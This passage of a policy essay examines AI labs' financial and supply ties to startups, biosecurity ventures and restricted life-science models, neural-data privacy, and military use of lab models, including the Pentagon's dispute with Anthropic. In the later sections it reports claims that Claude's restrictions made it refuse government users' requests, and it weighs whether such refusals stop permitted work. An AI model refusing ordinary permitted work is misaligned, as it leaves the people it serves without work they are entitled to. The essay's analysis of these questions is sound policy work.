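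The face value of the credits is also a poor measure of what each side gives up. Inc. Russia cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the heaviest users of a $200 monthly Claude subscription could use $8,000 worth of Claude at Anthropic's list prices. Few customers use that much, and the estimate doesn't measure Anthropic's costs, but it shows that list prices can be far above what people pay.

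Suppose it costs OpenAI 30% of the list price to provide credits. Then $1.5 million in credits costs it $450,000, and in return it gets 6% of a startup valued at $25 million post-money. Walker (2025), in *The YC Deal Is Right in Line With Market SAFE Terms*, found that startups raising $500,000 in 2025 typically sold 7%. At that rate $450,000 would buy 6.3%, so under these assumptions OpenAI would be paying about the market price. The startup might do worse, because if it would otherwise have bought only $600,000 of AI usage, the other $900,000 of credits saves it nothing.

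### The cost of leaving

An ordinary 6% shareholding would not let OpenAI outvote the founders, and a standard SAFE carries no vote until it converts. The cost of changing suppliers can give the lab more influence, even if it owns no stake in the startup.

Changing supplier may mean altering the product, testing it again and adapting internal systems, according to the Wall Street Journal story, as summarised by Singh in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are funding startups with AI credits*. Imagine a startup that has used up its credits and now pays a lab $1 million a year. Moving to a rival would take three engineers five months, at $20,000 each per month, or $300,000 in total. If the startup looks two years ahead, moving saves money only if the rival charges over $150,000 a year less. The lab can therefore charge up to $150,000 a year more than the rival, which is 15% of the current bill,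 without giving the startup a financial reason to leave.

A small shareholding would barely restrain the lab. If it owned 6% of the startup and charged the extra $150,000, it would collect the whole sum and bear only $9,000 of the startup's loss through its shares. At 2.5% it would bear $3,750.

These figures are illustrative, and the cost of moving varies a lot. AI coding tools can now do much of the rewriting, and a startup that regularly tests its product on a second model can move more cheaply. But testing can remain expensive in a sensitive field. If a medical startup had to spend another $600,000 to check that its product still worked safely, its cost of moving would triple. A startup that relies on a restricted model may have no equivalent to move to.

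The type of credits also matters. Inc. Russia reported that startups can spend Amazon's cloud credits on other companies' models through Amazon's Bedrock service. Those credits tie a startup to Amazon's cloud but leave it freer to change models than credits from OpenAI or Anthropic would.

### A royalty instead of shares

A lab could also profit from a startup's work without owning any of the company. At a conference in February 2026, Altman said OpenAI might invest in or subsidise companies that use its AI heavily to discover drugs. It could pay for their use of its models and "get some royalty" from the discoveries, though he gave no rate. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026) reported that he also said OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time.

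A royalty is a share of a product's sales, and it can be worth far more than a similar percentage of the company. For example, if a drug has $1 billion in annual sales and earns its maker $250 million in profit before any royalty, a 2% royalty would pay the lab $20 million a year. A 2.5% shareholder would receive at most $6.25 million, even if the company paid out all of its profit and had never issued more shares. Someone who checked only the list of shareholders would also miss the royalty.

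A royalty brings no votes, but the contract could still give the lab influence. A company that collects royalties will usually want a right to inspect the accounts so it can check what it is owed. It might also ask for a say in any sale of the drug to another company. If the lab chose which projects to subsidise, it could affect which diseases the startup worked on. It would have a financial reason to prefer drugs with large markets, even when a less profitable drug, such as a treatment for a rare outbreak, would do more good.

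Supporters could answer that a startup pays a royalty only if a drug succeeds, while it has to repay a loan either way. This makes a royalty attractive to a startup with little cash, since many drug projects fail and the lab would lose what it had spent on them. But the parties have to agree on the royalty rate years before anyone knows how much the AI contributed.

### Whether labs co-opt startups

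The law professors Mark Lemley and Matthew Wansley make a broader case against such ties in *Coopting Disruption* (2025). They argue that no new company has displaced Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft in the past two decades partly because these firms look for technologies that might become threats, use money to influence the startups developing them, and decide which startups get the resources they need to grow. If a startup becomes a threat anyway, one of these firms can buy it and use its people and technology for the firm's own purposes.

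In this argument, a large company can influence a startup well before any purchase. A startup that depends on a large company for money and computing power has a reason to build products that complement the large company's instead of replacing them, and the large company learns early which ideas are working. Documents in the FTC study show that such concerns exist inside AI companies. One cloud company noted that its partner lab continued to feel a "competitive threat" from it, and another document described a risk that cloud companies would "clone" their partners' research.

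Lemley and Wansley wrote about the technology giants, so their argument does not apply directly to AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies that challenge those giants and compete hard with each other. But they now sell finished products as well as models, so they can gain from watching the startups that build on those models. A lab that supplies a startup and also sells a rival product has the conflict of interest that Lemley and Wansley describe.

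The reply is that startups get something valuable and can bargain. Credits let founders test more ideas, and Singh reported that some founders had postponed raising money because their costs had fallen. A founder who can wait may sell shares later at a higher price and keep more of the company. Other founders got better offers by making AI companies compete for them. OpenAI's change of terms supports this reply. Y Combinator companies first had to give up shares to get any of its new credits, but within about two months they were getting $500,000 worth for free.

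But that evidence comes from companies that every lab wanted, and mostly from before they chose a supplier. A founder can play two labs off against each other while the product would run equally well on either model. Three years later, the same founder may have no bargaining power because the code, the safety tests and perhaps a regulator's approval are all built around one model. The reply is also weaker for restricted models, because only one lab may be willing to approve the startup. A useful test is to ask when the startup last ran its whole product on another company's model, and how well it worked.

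## Lab-backed companies and programmes in biology

AI labs have a particularly wide range of ties in biology, from shares in startups to restricted models for drug companies and government laboratories. None of these ties requires an AI lab to handle a virus or run a clinical trial.

### Red Queen Bio and Valthos

Red Queen Bio grew out of Helix Nano, which develops mRNA medicines. Kwon told Seetharaman that Helix Nano had worked with OpenAI on tests of the biological risks of AI models. Helix Nano's founders, Hannu Rajaniemi and Nikolai Eroshenko, set up Red Queen Bio in 2025. Rajaniemi wrote at the launch that AI models had surprised them by inventing new laboratory methods, and that they worried the same progress would make the models better at designing viruses as well as drugs.

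The people who had helped OpenAI measure biological risk went on to sell a defence against it, partly with OpenAI's money. That makes some sense, because few people know both fields well. But a company that sells defences does better when threats look large, so someone independent should check its assessments of those threats.

Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures joined OpenAI in the $15 million first round, which OpenAI directors without a personal interest approved. By September 2026 the company had raised another $21 million. Constantin did not report how much of that came from OpenAI, so the lab's share could now be larger or smaller than after the first round.

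Red Queen Bio's first products will be antibodies, proteins that attach to a virus and can stop it infecting cells. An AI model proposes designs, the company grows cells that produce the antibodies, and the test results go back into the model to improve the next designs. Eroshenko told the Wall Street Journal that tighter-binding antibodies work in smaller amounts, which makes it easier to supply many people. The company is starting with bird flu and other influenza viruses, and later wants to work on coronaviruses, Ebola-like viruses and relatives of smallpox.

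Valthos raised $30 million in October 2025 in a round that included OpenAI's Startup Fund. It makes software, so most laboratory rules would not apply to it unless it also handles pathogens.

### Defensive co-scaling

Rajaniemi calls the theory behind Red Queen Bio "defensive co-scaling". He argues that biological risk grows with AI capabilities, which grow with companies' enormous spending on computing. Traditional biodefence, he says, will fall behind because it has flat public budgets and prepares for slow-changing threats. He proposes tying defence to the forces that drive AI.

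The company builds its drug development on the leading models and on automated laboratories, so each better model should also improve the defence. It also hopes to get funding from the AI industry, using ideas from catastrophe insurance, because no government can keep multiplying its biodefence budget.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has promoted a related idea called d/acc, which favours speeding up defensive technologies. Rajaniemi doubts that purely defensive tools can come first, because they depend on general-purpose models. If he is right, a tie to a lab is essential, because defenders always need the newest model, preferably before attackers can use it. A startup that lost access would soon fall behind. Red Queen Bio is a public benefit corporation, meaning its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Rajaniemi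 says its governance puts that purpose above any single partnership, but the company would still need a supplier of models.

The technical side of the theory works best for the parts of drug development that AI can speed up. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) puts the average time from finding a drug target to American approval at 10 to 15 years. If a drug takes 12 years, three of them for design and early testing, doing that part ten times faster would save 2.7 years and leave more than nine. An attacker doesn't need clinical trials or a regulator's approval. Red Queen Bio plans to do the slow work before an outbreak, which could help a great deal if the outbreak resembles something it prepared for. The plan therefore depends on the company forecasting threats well, but a more accurate forecast would also be more useful to an attacker.

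There is less evidence so far for the financial side. The AI industry has the money. A tenth of one percent of the investment OpenAI announced in February 2026 would be three times what Red Queen Bio has raised in total. Rajaniemi expects AI investors to refuse to carry the risk of another Covid-scale catastrophe. But investors pay to reduce risks they would otherwise bear, and most of the losses from a pandemic would fall on people who have no contract with an AI company. A law that made labs liable or required them to carry insurance could change this. Rajaniemi thinks governments must create the right incentives.

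Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, shares the company's complaint about money. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that AI was already crossing critical thresholds in biology and that too little investment was going into defensive technology.

### What defenders need to know, and who decides

Red Queen Bio has other knowledge besides its map of threats that could help an attacker. The company has to learn when an antibody would fail before it can trust the antibody. When it tests a lab's model, the results also show what the model might do for someone who got round its safeguards.

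It is also risky for the company to keep a finding secret, because vaccine makers then can't prepare for the threat and other scientists can't check whether it is real. Sharing results only with vetted partners is a compromise, but somebody has to choose the partners.

At an American university that receives federal money, several people share such decisions. Under a policy issued in July 2026, the lead scientist first assesses the project. If it looks risky, a committee of at least five specialists with no conflict of interest reviews it, and a national board reviews it again before the government funds it. At a privately funded startup, the managers and directors can decide alone. OpenAI might influence them as an investor, but the rights attached to its shares aren't public. OpenAI also decides which biological questions its models will answer.

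The startup and the lab both have commercial reasons to make bad decisions about what to disclose. A startup looking for money may want to publish a striking result, while a lab may prefer that nobody hears how its model failed a test. After Red Queen Bio's launch, some AI safety commentators complained that the company wouldn't explain what it was doing or how it would secure the work. Others replied that a young company facing hostile questions in public had good reason not to engage. That is fair, but it leaves outsiders relying on the company's word. The company could answer an independent reviewer's detailed questions in confidence, and the reviewer could then publish a conclusion without the sensitive details.

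### GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research, in April 2026. An organisation that wants to use it must pass what OpenAI calls a qualification and safety review, and there are now several ways to get access.

| Route | Who is eligible | Who pays | Early users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trusted access | Research organisations, at first only in the US and now worldwide | The user, at published prices since October 5, 2026 | Amgen, Moderna, Novo Nordisk |
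| Rosalind Biodefense | Developers of defensive tools worldwide, including companies, universities and nonprofits | OpenAI | Fourth Eon Biosecurity |
| Government access | Selected American and allied bodies with approved health or biodefence missions | Not announced | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory |

OpenAI says an applicant must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. A large drug company probably has the staff and systems for this, but a startup with ten employees may not. OpenAI offers organisations without a corporate account a workspace that it manages (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*), which should make the security conditions easier to meet.

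These conditions mostly concern the organisation and its systems, so a respectable company could pass the review and later start a project that OpenAI would not have approved. OpenAI says it monitors use of its models and enforces its rules. But in its announcements about GPT-Rosalind, it doesn't describe any outside check on whom it admits, or state how often it reviews an organisation after admitting it.

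It is also unclear how much capability the restriction withholds. OpenAI compared an updated GPT-Rosalind with GPT-5.5, its general model at the time. GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2% against 55.8% on helping with real laboratory protocols, and 27.5% against 25.1% on medicinal chemistry, so the general model already had most of the measured ability. The scores don't measure whether GPT-Rosalind will answer questions that the general model refuses, which matters more for judging the risk of admitting the wrong customer.

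OpenAI wants Rosalind Biodefense to support tools for early detection, screening and modelling how diseases spread. The government route involves more sensitive work. OpenAI reports that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use GPT-Rosalind in work that includes characterising emerging biological threats. Admitting the wrong user through this route could therefore do more harm than in ordinary drug research, though a government laboratory is also likely to have stricter security than a startup.

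### The British laboratory

The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced in October 2026, shows that AI companies can gain a large role in a sensitive field without buying shares. According to *Great Britain*, the St Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the government's announcement, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, restricted access and technical support. Google DeepMind will join research projects and "look to provide" access to its models. DeepMind already had its own biosecurity programme, with more than 15 partnerships, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*.

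At list price, the labs' credits make up as much as two thirds of the announced total. If providing them costs 30% of that price, the companies will spend up to £60 million, which is less than the government's £100 million. The credits still give the laboratory strong reasons to build its work around OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

The laboratory is to be an independent non-profit, with scientific advisers from universities, industry and charities. Stan noted that the government had not named a director, a site or a start date, so nobody can yet judge how independent it will be. Its independence matters because it will work with the medicines regulator to inform the regulation of drugs designed by AI, and the companies that supply its models also sell them to drug makers. According to Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs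 at Anthropic and welcomed the new laboratory, used to be the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

A sensible safeguard would be to let the laboratory's scientists choose models on merit and publish results that are unfavourable to a supplier. The government could also reserve some of its funding for models from other companies.

### American rules on dangerous research

US policy on the riskiest pathogen research depends mainly on who funds it. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment, if the work could also have significant negative consequences for society. Research that merely has the potential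 for such an outcome can get federal money only after a national board finds that it falls outside the ban.

The policy replaced rules that relied mainly on lists of pathogens and experiments. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, the new policy can apply to any biological agent. That makes it harder to avoid by choosing an unlisted organism, but gives scientists a vaguer test.

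A startup with only private money does not have to comply. The policy "strongly encourage[s]" such companies to set up equivalent oversight, and failing to do so may affect their chances of federal grants and contracts later. This could matter to a biodefence company, whose biggest customers are likely to include governments. The US government acknowledged in a footnote that stopping all such research in the country would take further legislation, and asked a working group to look at privately funded work.

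If the startup accepts a federal grant for life sciences research, it must check all its life sciences research against the policy's definitions, including projects that private investors fund. Each year it must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work that has non-federal funding. The policy urges the company to prevent the privately funded work but doesn't ban it. A company that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

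A grant would also require key researchers to disclose support from non-federal sources, including support in kind, so they would probably have to report free use of GPT-Rosalind or a large gift of credits from the lab. The lab itself has no duties under the policy merely because it invested in the startup or supplied its model.

The policy permits the development of medical countermeasures, which should protect most of what Red Queen Bio plans to do. But the government still wants funders to weigh the benefit of a countermeasure against the harm the research could cause. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quoted the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which said the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. If ASM is right, the policy could push some useful defensive research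 out of universities and into private companies, where it would get less scrutiny.

The new system is still starting up. Agencies had 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance, and institutions that receive federal life sciences funding have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees.

### Rules on handling pathogens

The American select-agent rules apply to privately funded companies too. They cover the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops. A startup that wants to keep one must register with the government, put its staff through security checks, follow safety and security plans, and accept inspections. Some especially risky experiments need separate approval.

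The rules also require a security check for anyone who owns at least half of the company or manages its work with the listed agents. An AI lab with a small stake and no part in running the laboratory has no duties under these rules. Red Queen Bio itself may never need to register if it keeps its promise not to make or isolate dangerous pathogens, although that depends on exactly what material it holds.

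Britain and the European Union regulate more of the laboratory work. Under Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, anyone who keeps listed pathogens or toxins must notify the Home Office, and the police can demand better security. Under separate rules, a company that genetically modifies any microorganism in a laboratory must assess the risks, notify the authorities, and get their consent for the more dangerous classes of work. EU countries apply similar rules under a 2009 directive.

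A British or European startup that wanted to make a virus more dangerous through genetic modification would therefore ordinarily need official consent, even if an AI lab provided all its funding. American federal law has no close equivalent for a private company working with an unlisted organism. The European rules are designed mainly to keep organisms contained, so they do little to control who reads the results. Like the American rules, they place duties on the organisation doing the work and not on its investors.

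### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Most biology startups order DNA from specialist suppliers. A careful supplier checks whether the sequence resembles one known to be dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. These checks are one of the few chances for an outsider to stop a dangerous design before anyone makes it.

The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it made federal life sciences funding conditional on buying from suppliers that follow a screening framework, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office. In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework. In *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, ASPR was still promising an update in early September 2026 once the new version was available.

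Lawyers and officials disagree about whether the old version of the framework still applies. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the executive order as cancelling it. An analysis for the California Legislature found that the order did not explicitly rescind the framework, but that Pennsylvania State University had told its researchers the framework was on pause.

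Jason Gammack, who runs a company that makes synthetic DNA, described the resulting system as "largely an honor system". He pointed out in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier that skips screening saves money and may win orders that careful rivals turn away. He also warned that screening works less well when AI designs sequences that look unlike any known threat. Fourth Eon is working on this problem by assessing what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. It would gain many more customers if screening became compulsory.

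California's AB 1864, a bill on synthetic DNA and the machines that make it, became law on September 30, 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1864*, 2026). It requires suppliers and equipment makers to follow a screening framework based on federal standards (GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026), so its strength will depend partly on what the federal government does next. The penalty may be weak. In the May version of the bill, it was a fine of up to $1,000, less than a supplier could make from one large order (California Senate Committee on Health, *AB 1864*, 2026).

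Senator Tom Cotton introduced a broader bill in January 2026 that would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter supporting compulsory screening and record-keeping, as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reported.

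Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, has urged ministers to introduce robust safeguards. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025 as part of a planned Biotech Act.

All these measures mainly target companies that sell DNA or the machines that make it. A startup buying from these companies would have to prove who it is and explain what it wants the material for, but the lab whose model suggested the sequence would not have to do anything.

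### Designs that exist only on a computer

The July policy does not cover most purely computational research, even when someone uses software to design a new biological agent. It does cover computational work involving foreign countries, institutions or people that the government has listed as a concern. It also applies if a federally funded researcher proposes to make a dangerous design in the laboratory. A White House group will monitor how AI and biology are developing together.

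There is a reasonable case for this exemption, because scientists run huge numbers of harmless simulations and reviewing all of them would slow the search for vaccines and drugs. But it also means that the fewest biological rules apply at the stage where an AI lab contributes most. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter limits at an even earlier stage, on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI.

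An American startup with no federal money could use a restricted model to rank possible threats and save the results on its own servers. If it had ordered no DNA and held no pathogens, none of the biology rules above would require it to secure the files or tell anyone that they exist, and none would require the lab to check the startup's security. Export controls might apply if the startup sent certain technical information abroad. OpenAI's own access conditions do require security, but OpenAI can change them.

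## Lab partnerships in brain interfaces and defence

Brain interfaces and defence pose different problems from biology. A brain-interface startup may share recordings of its patients' brain activity with a lab, and a defence company may supply a lab's model to soldiers whom the lab can't supervise.

### Merge Labs

Brain-computer interfaces turn brain signals into commands for a machine, and some can also stimulate the brain. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, raised $252 million in its January 2026 seed round from OpenAI, Bain Capital, Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. TechInformed put the reported valuation at roughly $850 million, which means the investors together bought about 30% of the company if that figure includes the new money, or about 23% if it doesn't. OpenAI has not disclosed how much it invested, according to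 The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*.

Companies such as Elon Musk's Neuralink place electrodes in the brain next to neurons, which gives a clear signal, but the electrodes reach only a few millimetres deep and can scar the tissue around them. Merge wants to use ultrasound, which can travel many centimetres into the brain. Sumner Norman, a Merge co-founder, told Core Memory that ultrasound can still pick out details a tenth of a millimetre across. The company plans to add proteins that attach to neurons and make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect.

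The founders haven't said how the proteins would get into the brain. Core Memory presumed they would use a gene therapy, but no current one could spread widely enough, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one outside the head. Merge intends to begin with medical trials and eventually sell to the general public. It has published no timetable and says it plans to "think in decades rather than years".

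### What data might pass to OpenAI

OpenAI promised to work with Merge on scientific foundation models "and other frontier tools". It expects AI to speed up the startup's research, and expects brain interfaces to need AI that can interpret a person's intent from weak and noisy signals. These uses need very different data. A model that helps design proteins can learn from protein sequences and laboratory results, which contain no private information, but a model that interprets intent has to learn from recordings of people's brain activity, matched with what those people were trying to do.

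Neither OpenAI in its announcement nor the founders in their interview with Core Memory explained which data the companies would share or who would own a model trained on it. Merge could send OpenAI its recordings, or it could keep them all and send only the finished text of a user's request.

Bashkansky (2026), a researcher who left OpenAI for another startup, Conduit, describes a middle course in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*. Conduit is building software that turns brain signals into text without surgery. Bashkansky imagines that by 2030 AI companies will train their models to work directly with Conduit's "latent representations", the lists of numbers that its software computes from a person's brain signals. This is one employee's forecast and is not evidence of Merge's plans. But a contract that protected only "recordings" might not cover these numbers, even though they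 could reveal more than the words the user meant to send.

Sending only text has problems too. In one of Bashkansky's scenes, set in 2027, someone making coffee briefly thinks about lunch with a job candidate, and an AI agent starts preparing material for the meeting. Bashkansky presents this as a convenience, but it also means the AI company has received a thought that the user never chose to send.

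The contract would mostly determine who owns the model, because no general American law gives a trained model to the people or company whose data went into it. If OpenAI adapted one of its own models using Merge's recordings, it would probably keep the result on its own computers, and Merge might then be unable to take its most valuable software to another supplier. Merge could switch suppliers more easily if it trained the model itself.

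The contract should also cover patients who change their minds, since deleting a recording doesn't delete what a model has learned from it. The FTC has sometimes made companies delete models as well as data, as in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app it accused of misleading users about face recognition. But patients can't count on the agency to bring a case.

### Medical-device approval

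An American company that wants to test a risky brain implant on people needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), approval from an ethics committee and the informed consent of each participant. Before selling the device, it generally has to show that the device is reasonably safe and effective. The FDA has guidance for implants that help people with paralysis or amputations. If Merge uses gene therapy to deliver its proteins, it will also have to meet the agency's rules for gene therapy.

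These duties fall on the company that sponsors the trial or makes the device. OpenAI wouldn't take them on by buying shares in Merge. As a supplier, it would face indirect scrutiny, because Merge would have to show that the whole device worked, including any OpenAI model inside it. Significant changes to an approved device can require another review, so Merge couldn't simply switch to each new OpenAI model. OpenAI would have direct duties if it made a finished medical device, which can include software.

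The FDA mainly assesses whether the device is safe and does what its maker claims. Its approval wouldn't determine whether OpenAI could use the recordings to train an unrelated product. A non-medical headset that only read brain signals to control a computer might not need approval, which would make privacy law much more important.

### Neural-data laws

In April 2024 Colorado amended its privacy law to classify neural data as sensitive, so a company needs a person's consent before using it. California, Montana and Connecticut have since passed their own versions, with different definitions.

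Colorado also distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. If OpenAI only ran a decoding program for Merge, it would probably be a processor and would have to follow Merge's instructions. If it used the recordings to improve its own products, it would probably become a controller and need valid consent for that use. Privacy law can therefore apply to an AI supplier that receives the data, but it places no duties on an investor that never receives any.

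Colorado's law has some large gaps. As enacted, it covers neural data only if a company uses the data, or intends to use it, to identify someone, which a program that turns thoughts into text need not do. The law also generally applies only to companies that handle data on at least 100,000 residents a year, or 25,000 if they sell data, and it exempts much medical research. Merge's first trials would probably involve too few people for the law to apply, so participants' protection would rest mainly on research rules and the consent form. Anyone assessing the tie should check whether that form names OpenAI and allows training on participants' data.

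The European Union's data protection law has no such size threshold and gives health data extra protection. It doesn't mention neural data by name, so a company might argue that recordings from a healthy person playing a game are not health data.

### How a lab's model reaches the military

In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to combine its models with Anduril's systems to help American forces detect and shoot down hostile drones. Anduril makes drones, sentry towers and interceptors. OpenAI's policy still banned using its models to develop or use weapons, although the company had removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" use that January. A spokesperson said the deal complied because it covered only defence against pilotless aircraft, according to Engadget's *OpenAI signs deal with Palmer Luckey’s Anduril to develop military AI*. The argument is reasonable, but many people would call a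 system that shoots down drones a weapon, so whether the deal complied depends heavily on how OpenAI reads its own policy.

By 2026 OpenAI's models were getting closer to offensive weapons through other partners. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) reported that two companies had included an open-source OpenAI model in successful entries to a $100 million Pentagon contest. The contest sought software that lets commanders direct drone swarms by voice, and a defence official said it would affect the systems' "lethality". The defence contractor Applied Intuition led one of the teams, which included the startup Noda AI. People familiar with the plans said OpenAI's model would only turn spoken orders into digital instructions and would not fly the drones or select targets. A mistake in that step could still send drones to the wrong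 place.

OpenAI said it would ensure that any use of its tools followed its policies. That is hard with an open model, because the partner can run the model on its own computers, where OpenAI cannot monitor its use or switch it off.

Anthropic's Claude reached the military through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. Claude ran in Amazon's cloud for top-secret work, and Pentagon staff used it through Palantir's programs, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*. One of those programs was Maven, which helps the military identify targets and plan strikes. Palantir is a large listed company, but a startup could supply a lab's model in the same way.

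Claude has since lost that position. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October 2026 that the Pentagon had replaced it without affecting operations. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reported that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar has a commercial interest in saying that Palantir's customers can switch models easily.

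Labs also supply armed forces directly. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and the startup Reflection, to put AI on its classified networks, DW reported. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO staff built and used AI agents in a November exercise with OpenAI's help.

### How a usage policy should bind a partner's customers

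A lab's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models. When a partner sells the model inside its own product, the lab may have a contract only with the partner. The partner then has to put the same limits into its contract with the customer and enforce them. If the partner doesn't, the lab can stop supplying the model.

The best public account of how this worked for Claude is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's partners had agreed to a special policy for military work. It allowed some things the commercial policy did not, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

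Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those bans. It couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model after delivering it. Software on the military version of Claude gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software couldn't block anything. The company could refuse to supply a newer model, but the old one would keep working.

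Even asking about a possible breach proved risky. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir executive about Claude's role. BGR reported that this offended Pentagon leaders. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research, later cited an incident of this kind as one reason for treating Anthropic as a security risk. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. A startup that depends on a military contract would have even more reason than Palantir to avoid passing on such questions.

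The wording of the contracts can also break the chain. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract to buy AI services. If a startup signs that clause but its agreement with a lab forbids some lawful uses, it may be unable to comply with both. The lab could hold the startup to its agreement, but couldn't sue the Pentagon over a policy that the Pentagon never accepted.

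### The dispute over Claude

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for warfare without human control, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. He also said the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

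Hegseth replied that other vendors had never raised these concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a term it usually reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Michael said Anthropic's policy preferences were "baked into the model" and could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

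The Pentagon made the two designations under separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation based on a law about sabotage by adversaries. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

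In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an "overly constrained" model could shut down during an operation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

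An army needs to know in advance what its tools will do, but a ban in a contract can't make a model stop in the middle of a battle. Refusals come from a model's training or from a filter, and other labs' models can refuse too. In the main example in Lin's ruling, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals while using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The Pentagon's stronger argument is that it may choose suppliers that accept its terms, and Lin agreed that it may.

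Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

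Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic's terms ban battlefield management and weapons development. The bans he described are much broader than the two that, according to Lin's ruling, Anthropic had insisted on keeping.

### What OpenAI's Pentagon contract adds

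OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", but says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a ban on high-stakes automated decisions. It argued in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it can enforce these limits better because its models run only in the cloud, it operates its own filters, and its staff with security clearances help the government use the models. It can also end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

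If these arrangements work as OpenAI describes, the company has more technical power to interrupt military work than Anthropic had. But its contractual limit on weapons is weaker. The published text bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The Pentagon's main directive on such weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve every strike. OpenAI says the contract locks in today's laws and policies, but the published clause gives a date only for that directive, not for the broader reference to law and policy.

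The amount of human control matters as much as whether there is any. Sankar said that AI doesn't pick targets, and that one person can now plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, a job that once took 50 people two weeks. That is about 14 seconds per strike. Other people may check the plan afterwards, but a contract that only requires a human in the process wouldn't guarantee a careful decision.

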